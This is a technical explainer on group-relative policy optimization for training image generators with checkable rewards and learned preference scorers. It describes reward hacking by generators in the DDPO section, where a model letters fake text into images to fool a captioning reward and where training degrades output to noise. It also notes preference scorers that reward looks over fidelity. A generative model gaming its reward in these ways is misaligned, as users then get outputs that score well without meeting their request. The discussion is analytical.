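# Group-relative policy optimization of image generators with checkable rewards

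## Image generators, group-relative training and the two kinds of reward

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. The pictures usually look convincing, but they often fail to match the prompt in simple ways. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports standard test results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open generator from Stability AI. The model drew the right number of objects for 50 percent of the counting prompts and put two objects in the requested arrangement for only 24 percent of the position prompts.

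Since that paper appeared in May 2025, many groups have tried to reduce such mistakes with reinforcement learning. The generator makes several images for one prompt, a rule scores each image, and training makes the generator more likely to produce images like the higher-scoring ones. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which was developed for language models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts over 200 papers that apply it to generators of images, video, speech and 3D shapes.

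The reward can come from two kinds of source. A checkable reward (usually called a "verifiable reward" in the literature) comes from a fixed rule for whether the image meets a stated requirement, such as four giraffes, a dog to the left of a bench, or a sign with the right letters. A learned scorer is a network trained on many human ratings or comparisons to predict, as a number, how much people would like the image. Developers of language models have good reasons to think checkable rewards are harder to cheat. This is less obvious for images, because a program needs another neural network to count giraffes.

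### How the generators learn to imitate

Most current image generators use flow matching. Training takes a real image x_0 and a sample of pure noise x_1, and blends them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

At t = 0 the blend is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is all noise. In between, the blend moves along a straight line at a constant velocity, x_1 − x_0. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the caption, and estimates that velocity. The training loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the true x_1 − x_0.

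Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise. At t = 0.25 the blend is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Going back along that velocity for a time of 0.25 gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the original pixel. The network cannot determine the exact velocity, because many pairs of image and noise produce the same blend. It minimizes its loss by predicting the average velocity over all those pairs.

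Generation runs the process backward, starting from fresh noise at t = 1 and following the estimated velocity in small steps until t = 0. SD3.5-M takes 40 steps by default. Only the starting noise is random, but reinforcement learning has to try different steps and compare the results, so Liu and colleagues make the steps random while keeping the same distribution of images.

Autoregressive image models work more like language models. A separate network compresses an image into a sequence of discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The generator predicts these tokens one at a time, assigning a probability to every possible token given the prompt and the tokens so far. Training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the data. To generate an image, the model samples each token in turn and adds it to the sequence, then a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Generation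 is therefore already random at every token, without changing the sampling method. OpenAI's first DALL-E (2021) and the more recent Janus-Pro both work this way.

Both procedures train a model to imitate data, and neither has a term for whether the picture meets the request. If the caption mentions four giraffes and the network is drifting toward three, the mistake only adds some squared error over some pixels to the flow-matching loss. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes likelihood and reconstruction losses as surrogates that often fit poorly with perception, meaning and physical plausibility. Reinforcement learning instead raises a chosen score directly. It needs only a number for each finished picture, not an example of the correct one. The drawback is that the score alone does not keep the output looking like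 a picture, unless it measures that.

### GRPO

Reinforcement learning treats the generator as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next step or token. After each batch of images, training makes the choices that led to good images more probable. Whether an image counts as good depends on the prompt as well as the reward, because a reward of 0.75 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one.

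Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, does this with a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, removed the value model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO. Their method samples a group of outputs for the same question and uses the group's average reward as the expected reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves one of three sets of model weights in memory. But GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt. Shao and colleagues drew 64 answers to each mathematics question, and Liu and colleagues drew 24 images for each prompt.

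For a group of G outputs with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take a toy group of four images for "a photo of four giraffes", and suppose the images show four, three, three and two giraffes and earn 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.18. The correct image gets an advantage of +1.41, the image with two giraffes gets −1.41, and the images with three giraffes get 0. Later in training the group may show four, four, four and three. Now the image with three giraffes gets −1.73, though its reward is still 0.75. Advantages depend entirely on the company an image keeps.

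The update then makes every step or token that produced an image more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the basic method, all steps of one image share the same advantage because the reward arrives only when the image is complete. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the probabilities.

The KL penalty further limits how far training moves the policy from the base model, the pretrained generator before reinforcement learning. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. With a high β, the generator stays close to the base model and changes only where doing so raises the reward substantially. Setting β = 0 removes the penalty. GRPO subtracts the penalty in the training objective, not from the reward,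 so the advantages above do not change with β.

GRPO does not require a checkable reward. Shao and colleagues used a learned reward model, and they argued that comparison within a group suits such models particularly well, because reward models are usually trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. The algorithm and the reward are therefore separate choices, and a result about one should not count as a result about the other.

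### Earlier work on diffusion models

Reinforcement learning on image generators predates GRPO. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) applied it to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, as flow-matching models do, but add fresh randomness at each step. Computing the probability of a finished image is intractable for such a model, but the probability of a single step is easy to compute because each step is a draw from a bell curve whose center the network outputs. Black and colleagues therefore treated each step as a separate decision and applied a standard policy-gradient update to it, a method they named denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

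They also normalized rewards using a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. This is close to the group-relative advantage. The main difference is that GRPO computes both statistics afresh from each group of images sampled together.

One of their rewards was simply the size of the file after JPEG compression. They picked it because captions hardly ever mention file size, so no prompt can ask for it and imitation cannot teach it. When the goal was a small file, the generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. When the goal was a large file, it added fine noise and sharp edges, and after enough training it produced nothing but noise. For another reward they used the LAION aesthetics predictor, which had learned from 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale of 1 to 10. The highest-rated images in that data were mostly artworks, and the generator duly moved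 from naturalistic animals to artistic drawings. (The aesthetic scores first published for DDPO need some care. Clark, Vicol and colleagues, who used DDPO as a baseline in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), got replacement results from its authors because the original code for that reward had a bug.)

Another DDPO reward measured the similarity between the prompt and a description of the image generated by LLaVA, a model that describes images in words. When prompts asked for a number of animals, the generator exploited this reward by writing text resembling the answer into the picture. One image has "sixx ttutttas" lettered above eight turtles. Black and colleagues had no general way to prevent this kind of reward exploitation. For the results they displayed, they manually chose the last saved model before the images began to deteriorate.

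### Three classes of reward

The term "verifiable reward" comes from work on language models. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which replaces the reward model with a deterministic function. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns a fixed amount, and any other answer earns 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a model for step-by-step reasoning, using rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks because they had led to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

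Liu and colleagues applied the term to images, calling object and text checks "verifiable" in contrast to "model-based" rewards such as PickScore. This split does not capture a difference that matters for the DeepSeek argument, so three classes of reward are more useful.

A program-only check uses code to compute the reward from the pixels, without a learned model. JPEG file size is the clearest example. Such a check makes no perceptual mistakes because it directly measures the quantity the requirement specifies. However, it works only for a narrow range of requirements, since nobody knows how to write plain code that recognizes a giraffe, for example.

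In a detector-based check, a learned object detector or text reader turns the picture into a list of labeled boxes or a string of letters, and a fixed rule compares this output with the prompt. The rule is as rigid as any in *Tulu 3*, but the detector or text reader can be wrong, and its errors carry over into the reward. How often this happens has to be measured.

With a learned scorer there is no separate rule. The network's output is the reward.

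The presence of a neural network therefore does not separate checkable rewards from learned scorers. What separates them is the question the network has to answer: "where are the giraffes?" has a right answer, and "which picture do people prefer?" has only a tendency. DeepSeek's reasoning applies without alteration to program-only checks. For detector-based checks, which account for most of the GRPO work on images, it applies only as far as the detector holds up against a generator that trains on its output. (The LLaVA reward in DDPO fits none of the classes neatly. It tests something like a requirement, but learned models supply both the description and the judgment of similarity.)

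### How learned scorers absorb human choices

HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network that maps images and captions into a shared space where an image lies near text that describes it. The fine-tuning moves images that people prefer closer to their prompts.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application for the purpose. A user types a prompt, gets two images, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A new image replaces the loser and the user chooses again. PickScore learned from 583,747 such choices by 4,375 people. For images with scores s_1 and s_2, the model's predicted probability that the user picks the first is

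exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2))

and training moves this prediction toward the actual choice. A lead of one point means a predicted 73 percent chance of winning. Only the gap enters the formula. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a PickScore value has no natural zero, and no particular value marks an image as finished.

On held-out choices, PickScore reached 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 68.0 percent for human judges and 56.8 percent for guessing. The judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind, so outperforming them is less impressive than it sounds. Their frequent errors also show how noisy the target is. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore sometimes prefers a better-looking image to one that is more faithful to the prompt.

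The first HPS learned from choices made on a Discord chat server. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) notes that these data lean strongly toward certain styles. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) wanted cleaner data for *Human Preference Score v2* and hired 57 people, who made 798,090 pairwise choices over about 434,000 images. The training method is nearly the same as for PickScore. The model predicts choices in its own test set with 83.3 percent accuracy, while two annotators agree 78.1 percent of the time. Benchmarks report the score as the similarity of image and prompt in CLIP's embedding space, multiplied by 100, and the scores of real generators fall in a narrow range. On photo prompts, the 2022-era Stable Diffusion v1.4 averages 27.27 and the best model in the comparison averages 27.99.

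The instructions to the annotators define what HPS v2 measures. Annotators considered both looks and fidelity to the prompt, but they were instructed to rank an attractive image above a distorted or blurry one even if the latter fit the prompt better. Fidelity decided the ranking when the images looked about equally good. One example in the guidelines uses the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head." The winning image shows a cat with elf ears and no horns, so it would fail a check for horns, but it ranks higher because its rival is blurry and badly built.

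### The GenEval and text rules

Most detector-based rewards in this field derive from GenEval, a benchmark by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023). Its 553 prompts follow six templates: a single object, two objects, a given number of objects, an object in a given color, two objects in a given arrangement, and two objects in different colors. The prompts use 80 everyday object categories, 11 colors, the numbers two to four, and four arrangements (above, below, left and right).

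The check starts with an object detector, Mask2Former, which finds and outlines each object. For most prompts it keeps every object with a confidence above 0.3. On counting prompts it tended to report too many doubtful objects, so Ghosh and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9. The program then counts the bounding boxes or compares the positions of their centers. For color, it crops the object, paints the background gray and has CLIP choose among the color names. The color check therefore depends on the same network that underlies HPS and PickScore, but uses it for a much narrower task. The result is pass or fail, and an image with any element wrong scores 0.

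Liu and colleagues use this pipeline for training but replace the all-or-nothing verdict with partial credit. For counting the reward is

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_ref is the number in the prompt and N_gen the number the detector finds. For position and color prompts, an image earns part of the reward when the object count is right, and the rest when the position or color is right as well. The paper does not fix the size of that part. A dog on the wrong side of the bench thus earns more than a bench with no dog.

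The task of writing text has its own rule, which is an OCR reward (from optical character recognition). The prompts ask for a sign with a given text, a text reader transcribes the sign, and the reward is

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

Here N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text and N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Some worked values:

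| Request | What the checker finds | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| four giraffes | four giraffes | 1 |
| four giraffes | three giraffes, or five | 0.75 |
| four giraffes | two giraffes | 0.5 |
| two giraffes | three giraffes | 0.5 |
| a sign with ENTERTAINMENT | ENTERTIANMENT | 0.85 |
| a sign with ENTERTAINMENT | no text | 0 |

The misspelled sign has two wrong characters out of thirteen, so it scores 1 − 2/13, or about 0.85. GenEval itself would fail the image with three giraffes, so the training reward differs from the benchmark score of the same name. Partial credit matters for GRPO because a pass-or-fail reward gives every image 0 when all 24 in a group are wrong, which leaves nothing to compare. The graded rule still ranks an image with three giraffes above one with two.

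These rules don't measure anything else in the picture, such as lighting, style or anatomy, so a giraffe with five legs counts as a giraffe if the detector labels it as one.

### Three comparisons

Checkable rewards and learned scorers could lead to different optimal models. Under the counting rule, every image with exactly four giraffes earns 1, whether it is a photograph at noon or a crayon sketch. Because these images earn the same reward, the KL penalty can preserve the base model's variety among them. Under PickScore, two different images almost never tie. Some style of picture will score above the rest, and the optimal model will favor that style as much as the KL penalty's weight, β, allows.

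The two kinds of reward could also differ in when they stop driving training. Once every image in a group gets full marks on a checkable reward, no image is above average and the group provides no training signal. A learned scorer has no such stopping point. Suppose four images score 27.1, 27.2, 27.3 and 27.4 on HPS v2, differences that few people would notice. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would give the same advantages, so the training signal is just as strong when there is almost nothing left to gain.

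Generators can exploit both learned scorers and rewards that contain no learned model. DDPO's file-size reward was of the second kind, and training on it still drove the generator to pure noise. A detector-based check can fail because the detector mistakenly passes an image without four giraffes, or because the image contains the four giraffes but is otherwise ruined. A learned scorer is more likely to fail because of an aesthetic bias it has picked up, as in HPS v2's higher score for the good-looking cat without horns.

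## How a flow-matching or autoregressive model becomes trainable by GRPO

GRPO needs a generator that produces different images for the same prompt and whose individual steps have computable probabilities. A standard flow-matching model largely lacks both because its sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx = v dt. The starting noise determines the whole path, and no randomness is added along the way.

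The probabilities are also a problem, because the current blend x_t fully determines the next one, leaving no spread of possible next steps for an update to shift. One can compute the density of a finished image by tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes space along the path, but this requires the divergence of the velocity field at every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe much of the work on training flow models with reinforcement learning as a search for workable substitutes for this calculation.

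### From a fixed path to a random one

Liu and colleagues add a little noise at every step and correct the drift to compensate. The ODE becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE),

dx = f dt + σ_t dw

where dw is a tiny random jolt, σ_t sets its size, and f is a drift still to be found. Individual paths may now wander, but at every t the whole population of half-finished images should have the same distribution p as before. Otherwise the network would receive inputs unlike those it learned from.

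The Fokker–Planck equation describes how such a population changes over time. For a single pixel value x, the two processes give

ODE: ∂p/∂t = −∂(v·p)/∂x

SDE: ∂p/∂t = −∂(f·p)/∂x + ½σ_t²·∂²p/∂x²

The last term is the spreading caused by the noise. Because ∂p/∂x equals p·∂(log p)/∂x, this term has the same form as a drift, and the two right-hand sides agree if

f = v + ½σ_t²·s, where s = ∂(log p)/∂x

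The slope s, known as the score, points toward pixel values that are more common at that noise level. (For a whole image, gradients and divergences replace the simple derivatives.) This SDE runs from image to noise. Generation runs the other way, and a standard result on reversing an SDE subtracts σ_t²·s from the drift:

dx = (v − ½σ_t²·s) dt + σ_t dw

Since dt is now negative, the score term pulls the image toward common values and offsets the spreading.

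The network outputs a velocity, not a score, but one follows from the other. For a known clean image x_0, the blend x_t has a bell curve with center (1 − t)·x_0 and standard deviation t, and the score of that curve is −x_1/t. Averaging over every pair of image and noise that could have produced x_t turns x_1 into the expected noise. That expected noise is x_t + (1 − t)·v, as substituting x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1 and v = x_1 − x_0 confirms. So

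s = −(x_t + (1 − t)·v) / t

and the pretrained network already contains everything the random sampler needs. Liu and colleagues contrast this with work on text-to-speech that made the model predict a mean and a variance for the velocity, which required retraining it.

For a step of size h, the sampler becomes

x_{t−h} = x_t − h·[v + (σ_t²/2t)·(x_t + (1 − t)·v)] + σ_t·√h·z

where z is fresh noise from a standard bell curve. Each step removes slightly more of the estimated noise than the ODE would and puts new noise in its place. Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)), with one adjustable noise level a. At a = 0.7 this gives 2.1 at t = 0.9 and only 0.23 at t = 0.1, so most of the exploration happens early, when the picture is still mostly noise.

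### One step in numbers

The earlier pixel has brightness 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise, so the blend at t = 0.5 is 0.2. With a = 0.7, σ_t is 0.7 and σ_t²/2t is 0.49. If the network predicts the pixel's velocity of −1.2 exactly, the noise estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.4, and the corrected drift is −1.2 + 0.49 × (−0.4) = −1.396.

A step of 0.1 then gives the next value a mean of 0.2 + 0.1396, or about 0.34, and a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.1, or about 0.22. The ODE would have given exactly 0.32.

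The two processes match exactly only for infinitely small steps. In this example, the old noise has a weight of 0.351 and the new noise has a weight of 0.221, which combine to √(0.351² + 0.221²) = 0.415, slightly more than the correct 0.4 at t = 0.4. The image is therefore slightly too noisy, and longer steps increase the error.

The policy now has a simple formula that GRPO can use because every step, as in DDPO, is a draw from a bell curve whose center the network determines. Suppose the draw is 0.55 and an update then changes the predicted velocity from −1.2 to −1.3. The center moves from 0.340 to 0.352, closer to 0.55, and the probability density there rises by about 5 percent.

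### The clipped objective and the KL term

Write ρ_{i,t} for that ratio, the probability of step t of image i under the current network divided by its probability under the network that generated the image. In the example ρ is 1.05. Training maximizes the average, over all images in the group and all steps, of

min(ρ_{i,t}·A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·KL_t

Here A_i is the advantage, and clip(…) keeps the ratio ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the advantage is positive, raising ρ improves the objective only up to 1 + ε, beyond which the gradient from this term is zero. If the advantage is negative, lowering ρ helps only down to 1 − ε. Clipping matters because training usually takes several gradient steps on one batch, so the network drifts from the one that generated the images.

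The KL term is also easy to compute. The current network and the base model have bell curves of equal width at each step, and the divergence between two such curves depends only on the distance between their centers:

KL_t = (h/2)·(σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t)²·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

where v_θ is the current network's velocity and v_ref the base model's. For the example pixel, with velocities of −1.3 and −1.2, this comes to about 0.0016. In practice, then, the KL penalty is a weighted squared difference between two velocity predictions. Liu and colleagues use β = 0.04 for the object and text rewards and 0.01 for PickScore.

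The formula constrains the path to the image, and so constrains the image only indirectly. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out that it can penalize a changed path even when the final images have the same distribution as before. The divergence between paths is an upper bound on the divergence between final distributions, so a small penalty guarantees a small change in the output distribution, but a large penalty doesn't necessarily mean that distribution has changed much.

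### How many steps and how much noise

Generating images takes most of the compute, so Liu and colleagues sample with 10 steps in training and keep the usual 40 at test time, a method they call denoising reduction. It made training more than four times as fast on all three tasks (objects, text and PickScore) without lowering the final reward. Using only 5 steps brought no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed learning.

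The 10-step images are visibly worse, with drifting colors and blurred detail, whereas 40 steps of the SDE look the same as 40 steps of the ODE. GRPO still works with the 10-step images because it only compares images within a group, and all of them are equally rough. The checker therefore grades worse images in training than users will eventually get.

The noise level, a, works best in a middle range. In a test with the OCR reward, Liu and colleagues found that a = 0.1 explores too little and learns slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, and raising it further to 1.0 made no difference. Still higher values ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, repeated the test on SD3.5-M with their own variant of the method, described below, and without a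 KL penalty. They also found that 0.7 works and 0.4 is too low, but 1.0 was clearly worse in their runs, so the upper limit seems to depend on the set-up.

### DanceGRPO

A second group published a similar conversion in the same month. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, a project of ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, start from a general theory of paths between noise and data and reach an SDE of the same form. Their version also covers older diffusion models, and they apply it to video. The main settings differ:

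| Setting | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Noise σ_t | 0.7·√(t/(1 − t)) | 0.3 |
| Images per prompt | 24 | 12 |
| Sampling steps in training | 10 | 25 for the FLUX model, 50 for Stable Diffusion |
| Steps used in the update | all | a random 60 percent |
| KL penalty | yes | none by default |

On FLUX, an open flow-matching model, noise levels below 0.3 clearly lowered the reward, and levels above it sometimes left visible grain in the images after training. The two papers use different scales for noise level. In the one-pixel example, a level of 0.3 would give a standard deviation of 0.095, compared with 0.22 in Flow-GRPO.

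DanceGRPO starts every image in a group from the same noise. An ODE sampler would then produce identical images, so all differences between them come from the noise added during sampling, and comparing them isolates the steps that training can change. Xue and colleagues chose shared starting noise because separate starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training on video.

They dropped the KL penalty after seeing little difference without it, but Liu and colleagues found that it protected image quality. The two groups mostly trained on different rewards, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

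Training on a random subset of steps saves computation. Xue and colleagues compared several choices of steps on an image version of the video generator HunyuanVideo. The first 30 percent of steps, starting from noise, contributed most to learning, but training on those alone did worse than training on all of them, probably because the model then gets no practice refining the image in later steps.

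When there are several rewards, DanceGRPO computes a separate advantage for each and adds them up:

A_i = Σ_k (r_i^k − μ^k) / σ^k

where μ^k and σ^k are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward k. This avoids having to put scorers with different scales on a common one, but it also removes any sense of how much a difference matters. Take the earlier group with four, three, three and two giraffes, whose advantages for counting are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Suppose the same images, in that order, have the earlier HPS v2 scores of 27.1 to 27.4, with advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The sums are +0.07, −0.45, +0.45 and −0.07. The strongest encouragement goes to an image with three giraffes, and the only correct image gets almost none, because of tiny differences in HPS.

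Many generators use guidance, which runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and extrapolates from the unprompted prediction past the prompted one to make the image follow the prompt more closely. Xue and colleagues found that guidance destabilizes training. They recommend turning it off for models that produce good images without it, such as FLUX. Stable Diffusion needs guidance, so for that model they train both predictions together, which doubles memory use, and take fewer gradient steps per batch.

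### Image tokens

An autoregressive image model needs none of this conversion, because it already samples every token from known probabilities. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AR-GRPO*, set it out for LlamaGen, a generator that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 16,384. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the ratio for token t of image i is

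ρ_{i,t} = π_θ(o_{i,t} | c, o_{i,<t}) / π_old(o_{i,t} | c, o_{i,<t})

where o_{i,t} is the token, c the prompt, o_{i,<t} the earlier tokens, π_θ the current model and π_old the one that generated the image. The clipped objective is the same as before, averaged over tokens in place of denoising steps. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.020 to 0.025, the ratio is 1.25. Yuan and colleagues use ε = 0.2, so for a positive advantage the incentive already ended at 1.2. (Xue and colleagues set ε to only 0.0001 for denoising steps. A single token's probability and the density of a whole noisy image react very differently to an update, so the two limits are hard to compare.)

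For the KL penalty, Yuan and colleagues estimate the divergence from the token that the model actually drew. With q as the base model's probability for that token divided by the current model's, the estimate is

q − log q − 1

which is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise. If the base model also gave the token 0.020, q is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.023.

### One reward for every step

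Basic GRPO gives every step the finished image's advantage, whether the steps are tokens or denoising moves. If an image with four giraffes has an advantage of +1.41, a step that nearly removed one of the giraffes also gets +1.41.

Tong and colleagues measured how often a step's effect on the reward fails to match the final outcome. They stopped the random sampler at intermediate points, finished the image with the deterministic ODE, and scored the result. Because the ODE adds no noise, this score roughly estimates the reward expected from that point. On most paths, it rose and fell repeatedly. Some steps lowered the expected reward yet received a large positive advantage because later steps raised it again.

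Their method, TP-GRPO, rewards each step by the change it makes:

r_t = R(image finished by ODE after step t) − R(image finished by ODE before step t)

GRPO then compares these changes across the group at each step. The changes along one path add up to the final reward minus the reward of an image made by the ODE alone, so the method divides that difference among the steps without adding any reward.

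TP-GRPO also makes an exception for what Tong and colleagues call turning points. Suppose the images finished by ODE from successive points on a four-step path score 0.75 at the start and then 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The first step lowered the score, and the second reversed the decline and began the path's overall rise. The second step raised the score by only 0.25, but TP-GRPO credits it with the full gain from that step to the end, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, on the view that later steps built on it. Similarly, a step that turns a rising path into a falling one gets a larger penalty. The rule uses only the signs of the changes to identify turning points, so it is an assumption that the second step caused the later gains.

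In runs on SD3.5-M with equal settings, the better of two TP-GRPO variants raised the GenEval score from 0.967 to 0.973, text accuracy from 0.958 to 0.972 and PickScore from 24.02 to 24.73. The first two scores were already close to their maximum. Training sped up most clearly on PickScore. Without a KL penalty, TP-GRPO needed about 700 training steps to reach a reward that took Flow-GRPO about 2,300. Tong and colleagues attribute this to PickScore having no upper bound. Each training step takes longer because of the extra images, but TP-GRPO also did better on PickScore at equal running time. Adding noise in only eight of the ten sampling steps was faster and gave slightly better results, since the last one or two steps barely affect the picture. Performance dropped sharply when noise was added in only four steps.

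*Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces VGPO, which uses an estimate that takes less compute. After each random step, VGPO predicts the final image in one ODE step and scores the prediction. The value Q_t of a step is its own score plus the discounted scores of all later steps. Steps with a high value relative to the path's average also get more weight in the update. This weighting favors early steps because their sums have more terms. With a discount of 0.9 and ten identical scores, the first step would weigh more than six times as much as the last.

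VGPO changes the advantage as well. Leaving the weight aside, its formula simplifies to

A = (Q − mean(Q)) / std(Q) + k·Q

with k a constant chosen for each task. The first part is ordinary GRPO and the second depends on the value itself. When all images in a group score the same, the first part vanishes and k·Q remains. A group in which every image has exactly four giraffes therefore continues to drive training, where ordinary GRPO would stop. A group in which every image scores 0 still teaches nothing.

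VGPO's reported gains in accuracy over Flow-GRPO are small. Without a KL penalty, GenEval rose from 0.95 to 0.97 and text accuracy from 0.93 to 0.95. Image quality improved more. On the object task, the score from DeQA, a model that rates visible distortions, was 2.77 after Flow-GRPO and 3.45 after VGPO, both below the untrained SD3.5-M's 4.07. With a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO reduced image quality much less, and the corresponding scores were 4.01 and 4.05. Shao, Xiao and colleagues tested VGPO's two parts separately on the text task. The step values mainly made learning faster, and the extra advantage term gave better-looking images at the same text accuracy.

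### Reusing old samples

GRPO discards its images after each update, including rare successes on hard prompts. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the best sampling path from a group and later mixes it with newly generated paths in another group for the same prompt. It keeps at most one path per prompt and gradually lowers the stored path's reward so that newer paths replace it.

A stored path comes from an older version of the network. If the ratio ρ used that older network's probabilities as its denominator, the clipping rule would measure the distance from a network many updates back. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and it clipped over 40 percent of the reused samples. They instead leave ρ unchanged and multiply the path's whole contribution by the probability of the full path under the recent network divided by its probability under the old one, which reduced the clipped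 share to 11.8 percent.

In the last denoising steps, the noise is so small that the bell curve narrows to a spike, and a tiny change in the network alters the probability enormously. OP-GRPO therefore cuts off the stored path before these steps and generates them anew.

On average, the method reached Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34.2 percent of the training steps Flow-GRPO used. After 1,020 steps on the object task, it scored 0.88 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68, though their best scores were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.95. Without the correction factor, training diverged. A higher share of reused samples sped up learning but made it less stable. The correction leaves some bias because it treats the stored path as an ordinary draw from the old network, when it was the best of its group.

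### Training without step probabilities

An alternative family of methods treats the finished image as a single action, as Passaro and colleagues explain, and uses the ordinary flow-matching loss in place of the image's probability. This avoids both random sampling and step probabilities. A network that predicts velocities well on noisy versions of an image is likely to generate that image. With suitable weights on the noise levels, the negative loss is a lower bound on the log-probability, up to a constant.

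The generator makes a group of images with any sampler, and the algorithm computes each image's advantage from the group's rewards. As in pretraining, it then blends each image with fresh noise at a random t and computes the squared error of the predicted velocity, but it weights that error by the image's advantage. This trains the network toward images with positive advantages and away from those with negative ones.

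Pushing the model away from bad images matters. Liu and colleagues used an older, related method, reward-weighted regression, as a baseline, and its results did not improve over time. Its weights are always positive, so the model still learns to imitate bad images, but less strongly than good ones.

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) introduced a version that learns from both kinds. It converts the reward into a number r between 0 and 1, which splits the old network's output into a good part and a bad part. As *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) sets out, the method does not train a separate network for each part. It defines two velocities from the old network's prediction v_old and the new one's v_θ:

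v⁺ = (1 − κ)·v_old + κ·v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + κ)·v_old − κ·v_θ

where κ sets the strength. The loss is r·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − v‖², with v the true velocity for the generated image and its fresh noise. Suppose v is −1.2, the old network predicts −1.0, and κ is 1. For a perfect image (r = 1) the loss is smallest at v_θ = −1.2, and the network moves toward the image. For a failed one (r = 0) the minimum is at −0.8, equally far in the opposite direction. At r = 0.5 it stays at −1.0.

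*Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026), or RAM, reaches a similar rule from control theory. In the form that Passaro and colleagues use, the network trains toward the target

v_θ + β·(v_ref − v_θ) + (A/α)·(v − v_old)

where α is a scale factor and the training step treats the target as a fixed number. The middle term pulls toward the base model, as the KL penalty does. With the same numbers, α = 1 and β = 0, an advantage of +1.41 shifts the target by −0.28 and one of −1.41 shifts it by +0.28. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) shows that RAM, DiffusionNFT and several related methods are all forms of one reward-weighted velocity regression.

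These methods train much faster than Flow-GRPO. *DiffusionNFT* reports up to 25 times the efficiency, and Passaro and colleagues, who build on RAM, trained SD3.5-M on the object and text rewards 36 to 41 times faster. One reason is that a finished image can supply any number of training examples, each with fresh noise, whereas the steps of a single random path are strongly correlated. These methods can also use the efficient deterministic sampler.

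Passaro and colleagues found that RAM, though fast, reached high rewards but produced less varied images. For the prompt of a zebra to the right of a fire hydrant, its images from different starting noise resembled one another more than the base model's did. They added a term to the advantage that directly rewards variety or closeness to the base model's distribution, which increased diversity by up to 29 percent at the same reward.

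How the loss weights different noise levels also affects stability. A network's error can be measured on the velocity, the clean image or the noise. Each can be computed from the others, so the choice only changes how much each noise level counts. An error in the velocity counts t² times as much when measured on the clean image and (1 − t)² times as much when measured on the noise. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) reports that, in small-scale experiments on CIFAR images, switching from velocity to clean-image weighting greatly reduced the deterioration seen with an early method of this family. The best weighting varied with the reward and the network's current state, so a setting tuned on one reward may not suit another.

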